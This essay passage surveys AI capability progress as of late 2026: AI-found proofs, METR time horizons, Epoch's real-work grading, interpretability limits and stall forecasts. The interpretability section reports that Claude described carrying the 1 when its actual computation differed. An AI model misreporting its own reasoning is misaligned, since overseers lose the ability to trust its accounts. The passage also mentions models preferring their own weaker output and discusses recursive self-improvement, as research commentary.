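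Mathematicians also have a large backlog of AI proofs to understand. In October OpenAI released several hundred results at once (Aaronson counts 372 and Williams 706). *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the next day, said that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz had worked on for as long as Aaronson had known her. She found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI, and had to ask Astra to assemble a basic claim from pieces scattered through it.

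Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, describes a widespread view among mathematicians in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026). On this view, proving theorems was always a proxy for the real goal of advancing human understanding, and it is a worse proxy when proofs can arrive without that understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for proofs. The gap here is in understanding the mathematics rather than the model, so it is not quite what people usually mean when they say that capability has outrun understanding. It still makes the researchers' problem harder, because anyone who wants to explain how Claude found the proof must first understand the proof.

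### How long a task models can finish

Williams reports that Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann result is the one people had named in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Williams also reports another reading, that the ability to prove hard theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure for following progress outside mathematics, although most of its tasks involve software. Skilled people first do each task against the clock, and their time serves as its difficulty. METR then records which tasks a model completes. In its original 2025 method, it fitted a curve of the form

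p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With h = 27 and b = 1, for example, a model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under 7 hours and 20% of those that take 108. The hours are always a person's hours. They don't show how long the model works, or how long it could work unsupervised in an ordinary job.

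*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizons of AI models, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures imply a doubling about every 4.2 months, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

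The full title of METR's post adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that the tasks take people so long. A single attempt at a 27-hour task takes more than three working days. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be ten times longer in a year, and METR would need people to spend almost seven weeks on each attempt. The update already includes tasks whose human time METR estimated rather than measured, which adds error. The other reason is that many long tasks have no answer key, so someone has to judge the result.

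### Work without an answer key

METR's update included some tasks of this second kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. These failures show where models stand now, but Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

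Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on Epoch's own work. Staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

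Models that look equal on an index differed by 17 points on Epoch's tasks, which is a warning to anyone who chooses a model by its benchmark scores. Saturation may hide some of the difference, and the index may give too little weight to the skills Epoch needs. Epoch is only one employer, and another might see a smaller gap or a different model do best. Epoch's staff also know their projects and their colleagues' expectations, which probably makes their standard harder for an outsider to meet.

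The models' mistakes are more informative than the averages. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses are consistent with Astra's part in the spanning-tree result because a proof either works or fails, and Lean rejects a failed proof even if the model prefers it. A model writing a report for Epoch gets no such correction unless a person reads the report.

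Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. It has produced large gains in mathematics and coding because a program can reward right answers automatically. A choice of research direction cannot be rewarded quickly, because it may take months to find out whether it was good. If this explains the pattern, performance on judgement tasks should improve more slowly until developers find a better way to score them. The METR and Epoch results fit that explanation but do not establish it, because tasks without an answer key also differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on unwritten context.

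### How much developers can explain

Researchers can partly explain how a commercial model produces certain short answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit, 5, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Researchers therefore cannot rely on a model's description of its method in place of examining its computations.

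In the same work, the researchers' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words could take them hours. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis lasted weeks and depended on far more than one short answer. To explain why Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, researchers would have to trace an idea through a long stretch of reasoning, in a newer model, on mathematics they may not know themselves.

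In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". When Anthropic tries to shape Claude's character, the behaviour often changes only in narrow contexts. Developers choose this training and can test its effects as often as they like, but they still can't reliably predict how far those effects will spread. This is direct evidence that researchers' understanding is incomplete. It is more telling than the fact that nobody can name every feature in the network, because an engineer can do without a full list of parts if she can predict what an adjustment will do.

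For mathematics the gap has few immediate consequences, because Lean will catch a bad proof however the model produced it. The kind of work Epoch tested has no equivalent safeguard, so people have to read the output or trust the model. Trusting it would be more reasonable if researchers could explain how it reaches its conclusions, but so far they understand models least in this kind of work, where understanding would be most useful.

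### The forecast of a stall

LeCun has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He thinks they lack a world model, the part of a system that predicts what will happen if it takes a given action. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that make such predictions in an abstract form, without predicting every pixel or word, and use them to plan. He is not asking for theory to come first, and in 2017 he defended inventions that came before their theories.

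He also gave a simple argument against producing text one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still right is

(1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is almost never right. By the same reasoning, if a model averaged one fatal error per million lines of Lean, a proof of 17 million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of being correct.

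The Riemann proof shows that a system can check its work and go back to fix a bad step, which this calculation leaves out. Even for unchecked work, the formula sets no fixed limit on length. Half the answers are right at a length of about 0.69/e, where e is the error rate, so a 27-fold reduction in the error rate makes that length 27 times greater. LeCun's argument identifies a real problem for long answers that cannot be checked, but it does not show that the problem is permanent.

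The psychologist Gary Marcus made a broader forecast in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He pointed out that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, and recommended combining neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Progress since then has been much faster than his title suggested. Marcus could fairly reply that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Lean, which is such a system. This is some evidence against the view that bigger networks alone explain the progress. It is a weaker defense of his forecast of a stall, since companies were free to add such tools and did.

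Experts closer to the problem were wrong too. Zador recalls that Tao said in October 2026 that AI still could not make headway on the Riemann hypothesis and that doing so would take something beyond current AI. Tao thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof appeared about five weeks later. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had put a 10% chance on AI solving another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Tao had also said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Zador is right that it needed no new type of mathematics, the forecasts were wrong partly because the problem was easier for existing methods than it looked. Mathematicians cannot settle whether he is right until they have understood the proof.

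Overall progress has not stalled either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of research at Anthropic. The study estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, may be less than a year away.

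That extrapolation goes well beyond the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate draws partly on an index of benchmark scores, and Epoch's test suggests that such an index can miss large differences in real work. Still, even the bottom of the range is faster than before, contrary to what someone expecting a stall would have predicted. This faster pace also fits Amodei's worry that very capable systems would arrive before interpretability was ready.

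The results in this section mostly don't test the physical part of LeCun's forecast. A model can prove a theorem without being able to predict what happens when a robot tips a full cup. The games in ARC-AGI-3 do require models to work out hidden rules by acting, but they take place on small grids. Someone could accept all of these results and still expect language models to be poor at controlling a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

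Whether models' judgement has stalled is a more open question than LeCun's supporters or critics sometimes allow. Models are still worse than good researchers at deciding what is worth doing, but one round of tests isn't enough to tell whether they have stopped improving. METR and Epoch would have to repeat the same hand-graded tasks on several generations of models, with the human standard held fixed, to find out whether the gap is closing.
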